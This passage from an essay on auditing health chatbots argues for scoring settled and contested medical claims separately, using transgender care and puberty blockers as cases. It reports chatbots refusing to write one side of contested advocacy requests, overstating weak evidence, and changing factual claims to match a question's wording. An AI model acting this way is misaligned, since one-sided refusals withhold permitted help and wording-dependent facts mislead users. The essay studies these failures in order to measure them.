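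The topic mattered at least as much. In The Straits Times' *AI chatbots are pretty bad at dishing out health advice*, Carsten Eickhoff, a professor of medical data science, reports that roughly a quarter of the answers on vaccines and cancer were problematic. If so, about two thirds of the answers on the other three topics must have been problematic for the overall rate to reach the 50% in the headlines. Neither group of topics had a rate close to that average.

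Eickhoff notes that vaccines and cancer have large, well-organised bodies of research, while rigorous evidence on nutrition and athletic performance is thinner. This fits the idea that chatbots do better where the evidence is stronger, but the five topics don't divide clearly into settled and contested. Tiller's team chose subjects prone to misinformation, and BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, a press release from the journal's publisher, describes the questions as having clear, evidence-based answers, so much of the variation in performance was probably among settled questions. Separating settled from contested questions would not have revealed that variation, so an auditor may need to report other differences too.

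The wording of the questions also affects what the 49.6% means. Tiller's team wrote prompts to push the chatbots towards bad advice. One asked how much raw milk to drink for health benefits, which assumes it has some. Another asked which alternative therapies work better than chemotherapy. The chatbots usually warned that such therapies were unproven, but many went on to list acupuncture, herbal medicine and special diets, and some named clinics that offered them.

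The team acknowledged that this method may have overstated how often chatbots give problematic answers. Tiller defends it in HealthDay's *Study finds AI chatbots can give misleading health advice*, saying that people who already believe in raw milk will search in just those terms. Some surely will, but the audit doesn't show how many. Suppose that chatbots give problematic answers to 50% of leading questions and 20% of neutral ones. The rate in everyday use is then 23% if one real question in ten is leading, and 35% if half are. The audit measured roughly the rate for leading questions, but not the rate for neutral ones or the share of real questions that are leading.

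### What readers take from a score

A man who wants to know about blood tests and a mother who wants to know about blockers both read that model A scores 80%. For his question the relevant figure is 95%, so the pooled score is 15 points too low. For hers it is 20%, and the pooled score is 60 points too high. If S is the score on settled items and C the score on contested ones, the two errors are:

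- for a settled question, (1 − s) × (S − C);
- for a contested question, s × (S − C).

So when an audit has mostly settled items, the pooled score is most misleading for a reader with a contested question. Even the 20% only measures how often the model agreed with one answer key, not her chance of getting a correct answer.

All this assumes that readers apply the score to their own questions, and the news coverage of Tiller's audit gives some reason to think they do. The Spokesman-Review reported that chatbots "are giving users problematic medical advice about half the time" and did not mention the leading prompts. The Brussels Times ran a similarly general headline, *AI chatbots give misleading medical advice in 50% of cases*. But both articles reported that results varied by topic and type of question, so a careful reader could have learned that the figure was an average.

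Even professional writers seem to have misread the more detailed figures. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026) says that one in five of the wrong answers were dangerous. If this refers to the highly problematic answers, they were one in five of all answers and two in five of the wrong ones. BMJ Group says that 29 of 50 answers (58%) from Grok, xAI's chatbot, were highly problematic. The Straits Times gives 58% as Grok's share of problematic answers of any kind, which is more plausible, since BMJ Group's version would leave only 20 highly problematic answers among the other four chatbots. Publishing more numbers won't help much if readers can't tell what each percentage is a percentage of.

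Headlines show how journalists present a score, but not what readers conclude from it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from a model's answers. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't. People evidently don't assume that a model that is good at one thing is good at everything, which counts against the premise. But Vafa and colleagues also found that, where mistakes have serious consequences, short interactions leave people overconfident about the largest models. Their participants saw single answers rather than scores, and people may generalise more from a score because it looks like a summary.

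In *Questioning the AI* (2020), many designers of AI products were reluctant to show users an accuracy figure, partly because lay people might find it hard to interpret and partly because performance in use might not match the test. One said users struggle to know whether a confidence score means the system will do what they want. These are designers' impressions of their users, and they predate chatbots like ChatGPT.

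Researchers could run a simple, direct test by showing some people model A's 80% and others its two separate scores, then asking everyone how far they would trust the model on blood tests and on blockers. Similar answers from both groups would count against the premise about readers. Without such evidence, the argument shows that a pooled score can be badly wrong for a particular question, but not how many people it misleads.

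Readers may also mistakenly assume that a chatbot's correct answers will help them. An accuracy score can't show whether they will, however it is broken down. Eickhoff describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which chatbots working alone reached the right medical answer almost 95% of the time, but people using the same chatbots did so less than 35% of the time.

### Three objections

People who buy or regulate chatbots say they need one number to compare them. *More than Marketing?* (2024), a study of how practitioners use tests of AI models, found that people in research, product and policy work are comfortable using scores to compare models. It warns that the same scores may not show whether a model is good enough for a particular use. But a long list of subscores lets every company find one on which it came first.

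Two separate scores are still easy to compare when one model leads on both. If each model leads on one, as Azure and ChatGPT did in Melbourne, ranking them requires deciding how much each kind of question matters. Pooling the scores weights each kind by whatever mix of questions the auditor chose. A hospital that needs a single figure can instead weight the two scores by what its own patients ask.

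Comparisons also depend on which quality the auditor measures. Azure had the highest safety rating in Melbourne, at 97.9%, but answered only 69.3% of questions correctly. An audit of vegetarian and vegan nutrition advice, *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, put 58 questions to five chatbots and found that accuracy, empathy and readability differed between products. It concluded that performance "should not be reduced to a single overall score".

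Another objection is that the labels "settled" and "contested" depend on judgement, and a one-sided panel can abuse them. That is true, but a pooled score also relies on judgement, since it treats every item as though it had one right answer. The effect of a few doubtful labels is also easy to calculate. Suppose two of the ten contested items in the example should have counted as settled. If model A got both wrong, its settled score is 38 of 42, or 90%. If it got both right, the score is 40 of 42, or 95%. Either way, A does very well on settled items and badly on contested ones.

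A stronger objection to separate scores is that a "contested" label can excuse bad answers. Model B got eight settled items wrong. If its maker persuaded the auditor to relabel five of them as contested, B's settled score would rise from 80% (32 of 40) to 91% (32 of 35), while its pooled score would stay at 80%. The risk of such manipulation is a good reason to publish the pooled score alongside the separate ones and to finalize the labels before anyone sees the answers.

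In any case, the label covers only the verdict. A chatbot that invents a trial of puberty blockers should still lose marks for it.

### When pooling is harmless

A pooled score does not mislead if all the items are of one kind, or if the model does about equally well on settled and contested items. Model B scored 80% on each, so its overall 80% is an accurate summary, at least under that answer key. Pooling also does not change which model comes first when one model leads on every kind of question. Alice led both rivals on clinic questions and on general ones, so it would have come first whatever the mix.

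The score can also suit someone who cares about the average over many questions, provided the audit's mix of questions matches the mix they expect. The Melbourne questions came from the clinic's callers. If those calls were typical, the clinic's managers could use the pooled scores to estimate roughly how each chatbot would do on their phone line, and they could reasonably have preferred Azure to ChatGPT. A caller with a single question about contraception would still have been better off with ChatGPT.

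Even a correct ranking can lead people to trust a model too much. Vafa and colleagues describe two imaginary models, one that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do advanced calculus but not basic calculus. The second model scores higher on any set of questions that includes advanced calculus, and never scores lower on any other set. But a user who sees it solve advanced problems may trust it with basic calculus too, and get more wrong answers than someone who uses the first model only for arithmetic. A parent could make the same mistake with a chatbot that has been right about every blood test, and accept its answer about puberty blockers without asking anyone else.

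## Whether a good answer should present both sides

An auditor who scores settled and contested items separately still has to decide what counts as a good answer to a contested question. Giving both sides, as many people would suggest, works for some questions and fails badly on others, because a chatbot can make two opposite mistakes.

False balance means presenting a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one as equals. A chatbot does this if it tells someone on testosterone that experts disagree about whether to check their haematocrit. False certainty means presenting a disputed claim as established, for example by saying that studies have proved that puberty blockers relieve depression, or have proved that they don't.

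| Reply | On a settled question | On an evidence-contested question |
|---|---|---|
| "Experts disagree about this" | False balance | Accurate, though not very informative |
| "Research has shown that this works" | Accurate, if that is what the research found | False certainty |

People who disagree about whether a question is settled will therefore find different faults in the same reply. Suppose a chatbot tells a mother that the main American medical societies support puberty blockers for some adolescents, that England's health service has stopped prescribing them routinely, and that the evidence on their mental health effects is weak. A reader who thinks the benefits are proven will call this false balance. A reader who thinks the harms are proven will also call it false balance, but because it includes the American societies' view. If the chatbot leaves out England, the first reader will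 be satisfied and the second will complain of false certainty.

A chatbot can present both sides without giving every organisation equal weight. Just Tech's *Anti-Transgender Disinformation in the Age of Algorithmic Search Summaries* describes an AI-written search summary whose sources included "Transgender Interventions Harm Children", a blog post by the American College of Pediatricians. The College has a similar name to the American Academy of Pediatrics, but it is a small conservative group that split from the Academy in 2002. A reader could easily think that two comparable bodies disagree. There are much better sources for doubts about blockers, including the York and McMaster reviews, and a chatbot that used them would represent the sceptical case more fairly.

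Sometimes the request produces the false balance. PinkNews' *We asked seven AI tools to list ‘pros and cons’ of transphobia* (2025) reports that Grok supplied both. Its supposed pros included "consistency with biological determinism" and medical caution, and its cons included a conflict with scientific consensus. But caution about a treatment is not hostility towards the people who might take it. Listing caution as a benefit of transphobia implied both that prejudice has a medical benefit and that doctors who doubt the evidence are prejudiced, so people on either side could object.

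### 825 questions from Quora

Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2025), in *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter*, argue in detail against giving "all sides". In late 2023, they put 825 questions on transgender topics from the public question-and-answer site Quora to ChatGPT and Meta's Llama. The team wanted questions from ordinary people because academics write questions differently, according to Northeastern University's *When asking LLMs questions on trans issues, the answers may surprise you*. Most of the questions expressed anti-trans sentiment.

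The researchers judged the replies by their own knowledge of the trans community rather than a clinical guideline. Their method, reflexive analysis, uses a coder's background to understand a text, whereas most audits try to stop it from affecting the result. The team included transgender and cisgender people. They treated their disagreements as part of the findings, though a conventional audit might have had a third rater settle them.

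Most replies were pro-trans, even when the question was highly transphobic. The models did well on simple questions, such as how to use "they/them" pronouns, and worse on complicated ones, especially when describing medical issues. About 12% of the replies were openly transphobic, which would be roughly 200 out of 1,650 if both models answered every question. One of the strangest identified its writer as a 60-year-old Black woman and seemed unrelated to the question.

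Scheuerman and colleagues found that anti-trans sentiment was more often subtle than open. Michael Ann DeVito, a co-author who studies communication at Northeastern, told the university's news service that cisgender members of the team sometimes missed coded transphobia that their transgender colleagues noticed. The transgender members didn't always agree.

The coders may differ because transgender coders recognise hostile phrases that other people haven't learned to notice, or because they apply a stricter standard to the same phrases. No independent test for subtle transphobia exists to show which explanation is right. The 12% is easier to rely on because open hostility needs less interpretation, but it measures attitude rather than accuracy, and a supportive reply can still give the wrong hormone dose.

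### Three claims inside "the science is settled"

DeVito told Northeastern University that chatbots give people a "false impression that this is an issue with multiple sides" when "the science is actually really settled". She said that treatment works really well and that satisfaction with it is extraordinarily high. She worries mainly about undecided people, because she thinks committed opponents are unlikely to ask a chatbot or be persuaded by one. She also objects to replies that describe the treatment's success and then assure users of their right to disagree.

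Her argument depends on exactly what is settled. She mentions evidence about satisfaction, which is strong for adults. A 2021 analysis pooled 27 studies covering 7,928 people who had had transition surgery and found that about 1% regretted it. In the 2022 US Transgender Survey of more than 90,000 people, 98% of those taking hormones said the treatment had made them more satisfied with life. Both figures probably make treatment look better than it is. Many patients in the surgical studies were lost to follow-up, and the studies defined regret in different ways. The survey would have missed most people who had stopped treatment and no longer called themselves transgender. But for most patients to regret surgery, regret would have to be dozens of times more common than the studies found. It would therefore be false balance for a chatbot to tell an adult that experts are divided on whether most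 patients are satisfied.

Satisfaction is not the same as better mental health, although the Australian trial of testosterone also supports a short-term mental health benefit. The claim that treatment works is much weaker for minors, because the York, McMaster and NHMRC reviews could establish little about blockers and mental health. Adults' satisfaction with surgery can't make up for this lack of evidence, because the patients and the treatments are different. DeVito referred to "gender-affirming procedures" in general and may have had adult surgery in mind. A chatbot that repeated her words to the mother of a 13-year-old would overstate how certain the evidence is.

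DeVito also cares about respect for transgender people, and here she has a good argument against neutrality, because some questions of value are settled. For example, a chatbot has no reason to give the case for mocking a transgender patient. But other questions about respect are still disputed in law and ethics, such as whether an employer may require staff to use a colleague's pronouns against their own religious beliefs, and a chatbot should describe them as disputed.

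A chatbot can reasonably tell users that they have a right to disagree after describing the choice facing a particular family. Saying this after giving a figure for adult regret is a mistake, because it treats a finding as a matter of taste.

DeVito added that chatbots try to give both sides of every complex issue. But Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines* reports that even Grok, whose developers have tried to steer its politics, is surprisingly consistent in giving accurate answers on climate change, vaccines and evolution. Chatbots evidently don't hedge about everything the public argues about. When they hedge about transition care, they may be reflecting weak evidence or avoiding a heated subject, and only a comparison of individual claims can show which.

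### The complaint that chatbots take a side

Critics of transition care for minors say that chatbots present it as established medicine. In 2023 Gays Against Groomers, an American campaign group that opposes this care, asked ChatGPT to write a tweet condemning it. The Advocate's *‘Gays Against Groomers’ Outraged ChatGPT Refuses to Generate Anti-Transgender Content* reproduces the exchange. ChatGPT refused, saying it couldn't create content that "promotes harm", and invited "non-controversial requests". It then agreed to write a tweet in support, which said that every child deserves love and respect, called for inclusion and had a rainbow emoji.

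The supportive tweet hardly makes a medical claim. The false certainty is in the refusal, where ChatGPT stated that the care "has been shown to improve the well-being of transgender and gender-diverse individuals". The request was about minors, but that sentence doesn't distinguish them from adults. The group was therefore right about the overconfidence, though its evidence was a single exchange with a model OpenAI has long since replaced.

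The criticism that the model treated the two requests differently is also correct. The difference is a fault here because informed people oppose puberty blockers for minors for reasons that others can examine. Unequal treatment isn't always a fault, though. For example, a chatbot can sensibly write a tweet in favour of measles vaccination and refuse to write one claiming that the vaccine causes autism.

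A broader test produced a similar result. The Future of Free Speech, a research organisation, assessed six leading AI systems in February 2024. Two of its researchers, Jordi Calvet-Bademunt and Jacob Mchangama, wrote that spring that every chatbot refused to write posts against transgender women competing in women's tournaments, while most would write posts in favour. Although these posts were about sport rather than medicine, the result makes it less likely that the 2023 tweet was a fluke.

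President Trump made the complaint official in July 2025 with an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. As an example of ideology overriding judgement, it mentions a model that insisted a user shouldn't misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Both the question and the answer are absurd, and they are weak evidence of what a chatbot would tell someone about hormones.

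### Affirmation as the standard

Some researchers think neutrality is the wrong goal. *AffirmativeAI* (Long, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging chatbots by the principles of affirmative therapy, in which a therapist validates LGBTQ+ clients and takes their side against discrimination. The paper focuses on mental health support and names three requirements: an affirming attitude, accurate knowledge, and action suited to the person's situation. The last includes safety, because advice to come out to family may help some teenagers but could leave others homeless.

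Experienced LGBTQ+ therapists would apply the standard by first writing their own answers to a set of prompts. The chatbot would answer the same prompts, and the therapists would compare its replies with their own for affirmation, empathy, relevance and accuracy. Long and colleagues propose this method but don't report any scores.

They also suggest borrowing from a questionnaire for human therapists about lesbian, gay and bisexual clients. One knowledge question asks whether being born heterosexual brings "certain advantages" in society. A marker could find plenty of evidence that it does, but a religious conservative might object to the wording and call it a test of politics. An attitude question asks about the saying that one should love the sinner but hate the sin. Neither question tests whether a chatbot understands hormones, and the questionnaire would need new items to cover transgender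 clients.

The case for an affirming attitude toward someone in distress is convincing. A frightened 15-year-old who has just told a chatbot that she is transgender doesn't need a survey of opinion on whether transgender people exist. The standard becomes a problem if "affirming" also means endorsing a treatment. A chatbot can use the girl's name, take her distress seriously and help her find support while telling her that researchers don't know how much puberty blockers help. False certainty may comfort her that day but make her feel worse when she learns that the evidence is uncertain.

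Some users see this risk themselves. Hobbs and colleagues found that some of the people they surveyed avoided chatbots for fear of flattery, and an affirming reply means little to someone who suspects the chatbot would affirm anything. Transgender respondents felt much less positive about chatbots than the others did.

Scheuerman and colleagues recommend that auditors rely on "positional expertise", which people have because of who they are and how they live. *Amplifying Trans and Nonbinary Voices* (Ungless, Dev and colleagues, 2025) similarly offers a classification of harms centred on the trans and non-binary community. This expertise is valuable for judging whether a reply is insulting, or whether its advice would work in a transgender person's life, but it gives no special insight into facts such as how many patients dropped out of a bone density study. An auditor can use a panel of transgender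 people to assess tone and harm, and a mixed panel of specialists to assess the medical claims.

### What developers and the US government ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. The blogger Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the rules in the February 2025 edition, including "Assume an objective point of view", "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" and "Don't be sycophantic". In that edition, OpenAI asked its models to describe the significant views on a question and give each one attention in proportion to its support, which rules out false balance as well as taking sides. The rule on presenting perspectives means that a model should usually help someone argue for either side, so the lopsided refusal of 2023 would have broken it.

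OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says the company doesn't train its models to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". That is a good reason not to tell a family what to value. But OpenAI still has to decide which medical claims are well supported, because a model can't give views attention in proportion to their support without judging how well supported they are.

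Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes closer to distinguishing settled from contested questions. It asks Claude to be balanced and hold back its own opinions where reasonable people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, it asks Claude to say so plainly, even if some people won't like it. This guidance needs to be applied to one claim at a time, which is difficult. Someone who applied it to "puberty blockers" as a single topic could hedge about whether the drugs stop puberty, or sound sure that the drugs relieve depression.

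In November 2025 Anthropic also published a test of even-handedness. It used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics, with each pair requesting the same task from opposite sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the two replies for quality and willingness to help. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. All of these models now have successors.

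Anthropic measured even-handedness separately from how often a reply acknowledged the opposing view, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did only 28% of the time. A model can therefore be even-handed without presenting both sides in every answer. The test is whether a student who asks for an essay against puberty blockers and another who asks for one in favour get equally good essays.

Trump's 2025 order applies to language models that federal agencies buy, so it does not directly control what a chatbot tells a parent at home. It sets two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user has asked for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office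 told agencies to write both principles into their contracts.

The first principle, truth-seeking, would suit an audit of puberty blockers well. The second, neutrality, is less neutral than its name suggests, because the order lists "transgenderism" among the ideas it associates with bias. The US government is also a party to the medical dispute, since its health department has called blockers for minors ethically unjustified. A company that wanted a federal contract might avoid risk by leaving out the medical societies that support blockers. That would break the truth-seeking principle, but the company may not expect anyone to enforce it against such an omission.

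*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, published on the forum LessWrong, calls vague both-sidesism a common way for institutions to avoid looking biased. It proposes that models separate factual claims from value judgements and explain what follows from each set of values, which is better than a general rule about giving both sides. In reply to the mother of the 13-year-old, a chatbot could state what blockers do, what researchers don't know about mental health, and what going straight on to hormones could mean for fertility. It could then explain that parents who care most about present distress may lean one way, and those who care most about keeping fertility the other. This would help the mother more than two paragraphs of rival quotations, and a marker could check every factual statement in it.

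### When the question leans to one side

People often word a question in a way that reveals the answer they hope for. In October 2025 OpenAI published a test of about 500 political questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Its models stayed nearly objective on neutral questions and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Strongly worded liberal questions biased the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones did. The test covered politics in general, but if this also holds for transition care, a hopeful question could distort an answer more than a hostile one.

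Scheuerman and colleagues found that hostile questions mostly got pro-trans replies, but in the Stanford prompts on puberty blockers, a model's account of bone density changed with the question. These findings are compatible, because a model may keep the same tone while changing what it says about the facts.

What users reveal about themselves can also affect the answers they get. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that a factual answer shouldn't depend on the asker's identity, expertise or beliefs, and found that such details could change a model's accuracy and cause refusals. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) asked each of 50 questions three times with no stated identity, three times with a straight identity and three times with an LGBTQIA+ one. All 450 replies had some substance, but their content differed. In one case,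 all three replies offered a mother emotional support and held back practical guidance unless she asked again.

*CompAIssionate Other* (2026) gave six models 654 posts about suicidal thoughts, with an identity for the writer added to each. When the writer was transgender, the models blamed the distress on that identity in 3.5% of replies on average, ranging from 0% for Phi-4-mini to 9.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. A different prompt reduced the rate to 1.5% or less for every model. The models also offered a resource specific to transgender people in 19% of replies, which may be useful to someone in crisis. An auditor therefore shouldn't insist on identical replies for every identity. For example, a reply about fertility should cover eggs for a trans man and sperm for a trans woman.

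An auditor can, however, insist on consistent facts and calculate the minimum number of errors that an inconsistency implies. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about puberty blockers and bone density 40 times. When the question invites reassurance, the chatbot says that bone recovers fully in 14 of 20 replies and that it doesn't in 6. When the question invites alarm, it says that bone recovers fully in 4 of 20 replies and that it doesn't in 16. At least 18 of the 40 replies must be wrong, whichever claim is true. Chance would produce a gap this large between the two sets of replies less than one time in 200.

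If bone does recover fully, 22 of the 40 replies are wrong. If it doesn't, 18 are wrong. If p and q are the shares of replies that assert a claim under the two wordings, and all the others deny it, then:

error rate ≥ the smaller of (p + q)/2 and 1 − (p + q)/2

Here p is 0.7 and q is 0.2, so at least 45% of the replies are wrong, whatever the truth about bone. If nobody knows yet, all 40 replies are too certain.

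Paired requests for essays or tweets are harder to score this way. Someone must decide that both sides deserve equal help before an auditor can demand it. Otherwise, the test will reward a chatbot for arguing that vaccines cause autism as skilfully as it argues that they don't. Comparing the facts in a chatbot's replies avoids that decision, but it can only detect contradictions. If all 40 replies stated that bone recovers fully, they would be consistent, and the auditor would need the clinical studies to show that the chatbot was overconfident.

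## How to build and report an audit that separates the two

An auditor who wants separate results for settled and contested questions has to sort them before seeing any answers. The steps are:

1. Split mixed questions into single claims.
2. Ask a panel of clinicians with differing views to label each claim.
3. Put the labels and the panel's disagreements on record, with a date.
4. Write an answer key that states its own date and country.
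5. Question the chatbot, and score settled and contested claims by different schemes.
6. Report the two results separately.

### Splitting and labelling the claims

An auditor can ask the chatbot a broad question and mark each claim in the reply separately. A parent will type "Are puberty blockers reversible?", so the chatbot should get that question. The alternative is to ask narrower questions. *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions* used 20 single-purpose questions and matched them to named guideline sources. Narrow questions are easier to mark, but they don't show what a chatbot leaves out when somebody asks a broad one. If the auditor keeps the broad question, the claims in the reply should together count as one question.

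A panel of nine might include three clinicians who prescribe puberty blockers to minors, three who work with the same patients but oppose or restrict the treatment, and three specialists in evidence review. Each member independently and anonymously rates their agreement with the claim from 1 to 9. They also say whether a realistic study could change their mind, and whether people who agreed on every fact would still disagree about the claim.

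The auditor could call a claim settled if at least eight of the nine ratings are 7 or higher, or at least eight are 3 or lower, and most members think no realistic study would reverse the answer. Under this rule at least two people from each group have to agree, but one dissenter has no veto. If all nine choose 5 because nobody knows the answer, the auditor can reword the claim to say so and ask again. Other claims are contested, and the question about agreed facts helps show whether the dispute is over evidence or values. These records use invented ratings:

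| | Testosterone | Blockers |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Someone four months into treatment should have had a haematocrit test | Blockers reduce depression in adolescents with gender dysphoria |
| Ratings | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 7 | 8, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2 |
| Label | Settled | Evidence-contested |
| Answer key | Endocrine Society (2017) and US laboratory guidance (2026) | Very low certainty (McMaster, 2025) |
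| Possible harm from a wrong answer | Severe | No mark for the verdict |

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method on a large scale. Its test, NOHARM, is based on real requests from primary care doctors to specialists. Three physicians rated each of 4,249 possible actions from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 counted as agreement, but 6, 8 and 9 did not. Actions that scored 4 to 6 counted as uncertain and carried no harm rating. This stops disputes from distorting the harm figures, but those figures can't measure how well a model explains a dispute.

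To keep developers from training models on the questions, the auditor can deposit the labels in a dated archive, release them with the results, and keep some questions private for the next round. Wu and colleagues tested whether private questions can expose such training. They trained two models on their public cases, and both did almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones.

### What disagreement between markers shows

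Some benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, record disagreement between physicians. The best known is OpenAI's HealthBench, in which physicians judge whether replies meet written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

HealthBench's physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked information, but in only 13.4% where the only uncertainty was a genuine medical one and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. An auditor therefore can't find contested questions by looking for replies that markers score differently. Physicians may agree that a reply describes an open question well, which is encouraging for scoring such replies. But HealthBench covers general medicine, and its physicians were not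 a panel of opponents and supporters of one treatment.

In 94.1% of cases only two physicians marked the reply, so a disagreement doesn't show which of them held the unusual view. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest reporting results separately for consensus and contested cases, to distinguish real ability from "alignment with one physician faction".

In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a test of AI advice on cancer treatment, one oncologist's labels matched the answer key in all 50 cases and another's matched in 34. Seven of the 16 differences involved missing clinical information, so questions about hormones should give the patient's age, treatment and country if the answer depends on them. The first oncologist's perfect match shows that a second person can apply the key's definitions, but not that the definitions are right.

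How auditors handle disagreement between raters also matters. In *ER-Reason* (2025), an emergency medicine benchmark, a third physician resolved disagreements to produce one consensus score. The German benchmark in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) takes a better approach for contested claims: it combines several physicians' ratings but also records how far they disagreed.

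### Dating the answer key

Each entry in the key needs a source, an edition, a country and the date someone last checked it. A key from September 2026 that listed New Zealand's ban on new prescriptions of puberty blockers would have been out of date in October, when the High Court overturned the ban. If a question doesn't name a country, the key should accept a reply that asks where the user lives.

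Mistakes in an answer key can look like mistakes by a model. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a recheck of MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations. On a subset of difficult items, four models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original answers, and substantially higher when the researchers marked the same outputs against corrected answers. Auditors should save every reply so that they can mark it again when the answer key changes.

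### Scoring settled claims

For each settled claim, the key lists what a reply must contain. The marker then chooses one of three grades:

- correct (1 point), if the reply contains everything required and nothing false;
- incomplete (half a point), if it contains some of what is required and nothing false;
- wrong (no points), if it contains a relevant false statement or nothing that is required.

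The panel also decides in advance how much harm a wrong answer could do. Mild harm could have a weight of 1, moderate harm 2 and severe harm 4. If x is the points for a claim and w its weight, then:

harm-weighted score = sum of (w × x) / sum of w

Suppose an audit has ten settled claims, of which two are severe, three moderate and five mild. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the total is 19. A chatbot that gets only one mild claim wrong scores 18/19, or 95%. If its one error is severe, such as telling a patient not to worry about a new penis that has turned cold and blue, it scores 15/19, or 79%. In both cases it gets nine of the ten claims right. The weights are a value judgement, so the auditor should publish the plain counts too.

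Refusals earn no points, but the audit should record them in their own column. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of their cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the models' severe errors, so a marker who looks only for false statements will miss most of them.

### A settled-only test in andrology

Uysal, Alma and colleagues (2026), in *The doctors of the future*, wrote 70 questions about men's sexual and reproductive health, based only on strong recommendations backed by high-level evidence in the European Association of Urology's 2024 guideline. Three urologists scored each reply from 1 to 4 without knowing which chatbot had produced it, and a reply counted as good if its three scores totalled more than 9. ChatGPT-4o gave 56 good replies (80%), Gemini 2.0 Flash 37 and ChatGPT-4 35. Agreement among the urologists was substantial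 on the usual statistical scale.

Restricting the questions this way makes errors easy to interpret, since a chatbot that contradicts a strong, well-supported recommendation is probably wrong. But the test can't show whether the chatbot recognises weak evidence. A model could answer all 70 questions correctly and still tell a parent that blockers cure depression. Uysal and colleagues acknowledge that their questions left out uncertainty, missing data and conflicting information, and that this may have made the models look better than they would in practice.

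The same filter would also remove too much from an audit of transgender health. It would drop the haematocrit question, because the Endocrine Society's recommendation on monitoring is weak. A panel can keep that question. It can also identify a recommendation that one guideline states strongly but other experts dispute, which a filter based on a single guideline can't.

### Scoring contested claims

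A reply about a contested claim can earn four points, one for each of these:

- it reports the evidence correctly, including how certain it is;
- it attributes positions to the people or bodies that hold them;
- it separates facts from values;
- its factual claims stay the same when the user words the question differently.

The marker gives no point for the verdict, so a reply that leans towards treatment and one that leans against it can both earn four points. However, if a reply gives advice that nobody on the panel would defend, such as buying puberty blockers online without seeing a doctor, the marker scores that advice as an error on a settled claim.

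Suppose a mother asks whether to say yes to blockers for her 13-year-old, and a chatbot gives this invented answer:

> Puberty blockers pause puberty, and studies have shown that they improve teenagers' mental health. The American Academy of Pediatrics supports access to them, but England's health service no longer prescribes them routinely. Your decision will depend partly on how you weigh your child's distress now against keeping options open, such as having children later. A specialist team can help you think it through.

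The auditor also asks the question ten times in hopeful words and ten times in worried ones. The chatbot claims a proven benefit in nine replies to the hopeful wording and three replies to the worried wording. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 50.

| Criterion | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence and certainty | 0 | It presents a very low-certainty benefit as proven |
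| Attribution | 1 | It names two bodies and gives their positions correctly |
| Facts and values | 1 | It says which part of the decision depends on the family's priorities |
| Consistency | 0 | The claim of proven benefit depends on the wording |

The answer earns two points out of four. If it had included the very low certainty rating that reviews give the evidence on mental health, it would have earned a third point. Adding "I would say yes" or "I would wait" would not change the score.

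The marker scores the settled claims in the same reply separately. The statement that blockers pause puberty is correct. The mention of having children later is incomplete because it omits the risk to fertility of going straight from blockers to hormones.

A developer could train a chatbot to earn all four points by giving everyone the same careful paragraph. Markers should therefore check that the evidence in the reply applies to the patient in the question. For example, a paragraph about adults shouldn't earn the evidence point when the patient is 13.

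### How many questions an audit needs

In the audit by Tekin and colleagues, 11 of ChatGPT's 20 answers fully matched the guidelines, but another 20 questions of the same kind could easily have given a different figure. If p is the share correct and n the number of questions, the Wilson method gives a 95% interval of:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For 11 out of 20, the interval runs from about 34% to 74%, so the chatbot might fully match the guidelines on anywhere from a third to three quarters of such questions.

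Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one for small tests. The more common formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), makes small tests look too precise. If a chatbot answers all ten questions correctly, that formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's runs from 72% to 100%.

The common formula is still good enough for planning. To estimate a score near 80% to within 10 percentage points, an auditor needs 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1², or about 62 questions. Settled and contested questions are scored separately, so each group needs about 62. A margin of 5 points would take about 246 per group. In the 50-item example, model A's score of 2 out of 10 on contested items would have an interval from 6% to 51%.

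Claims from the same question aren't fully independent evidence. A model that misuses the word "reversible" may get several claims about reversibility wrong at once. If 62 claims come in groups of about four, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3, they give about as much information as 33 independent claims (62 / (1 + 3 × 0.3)).

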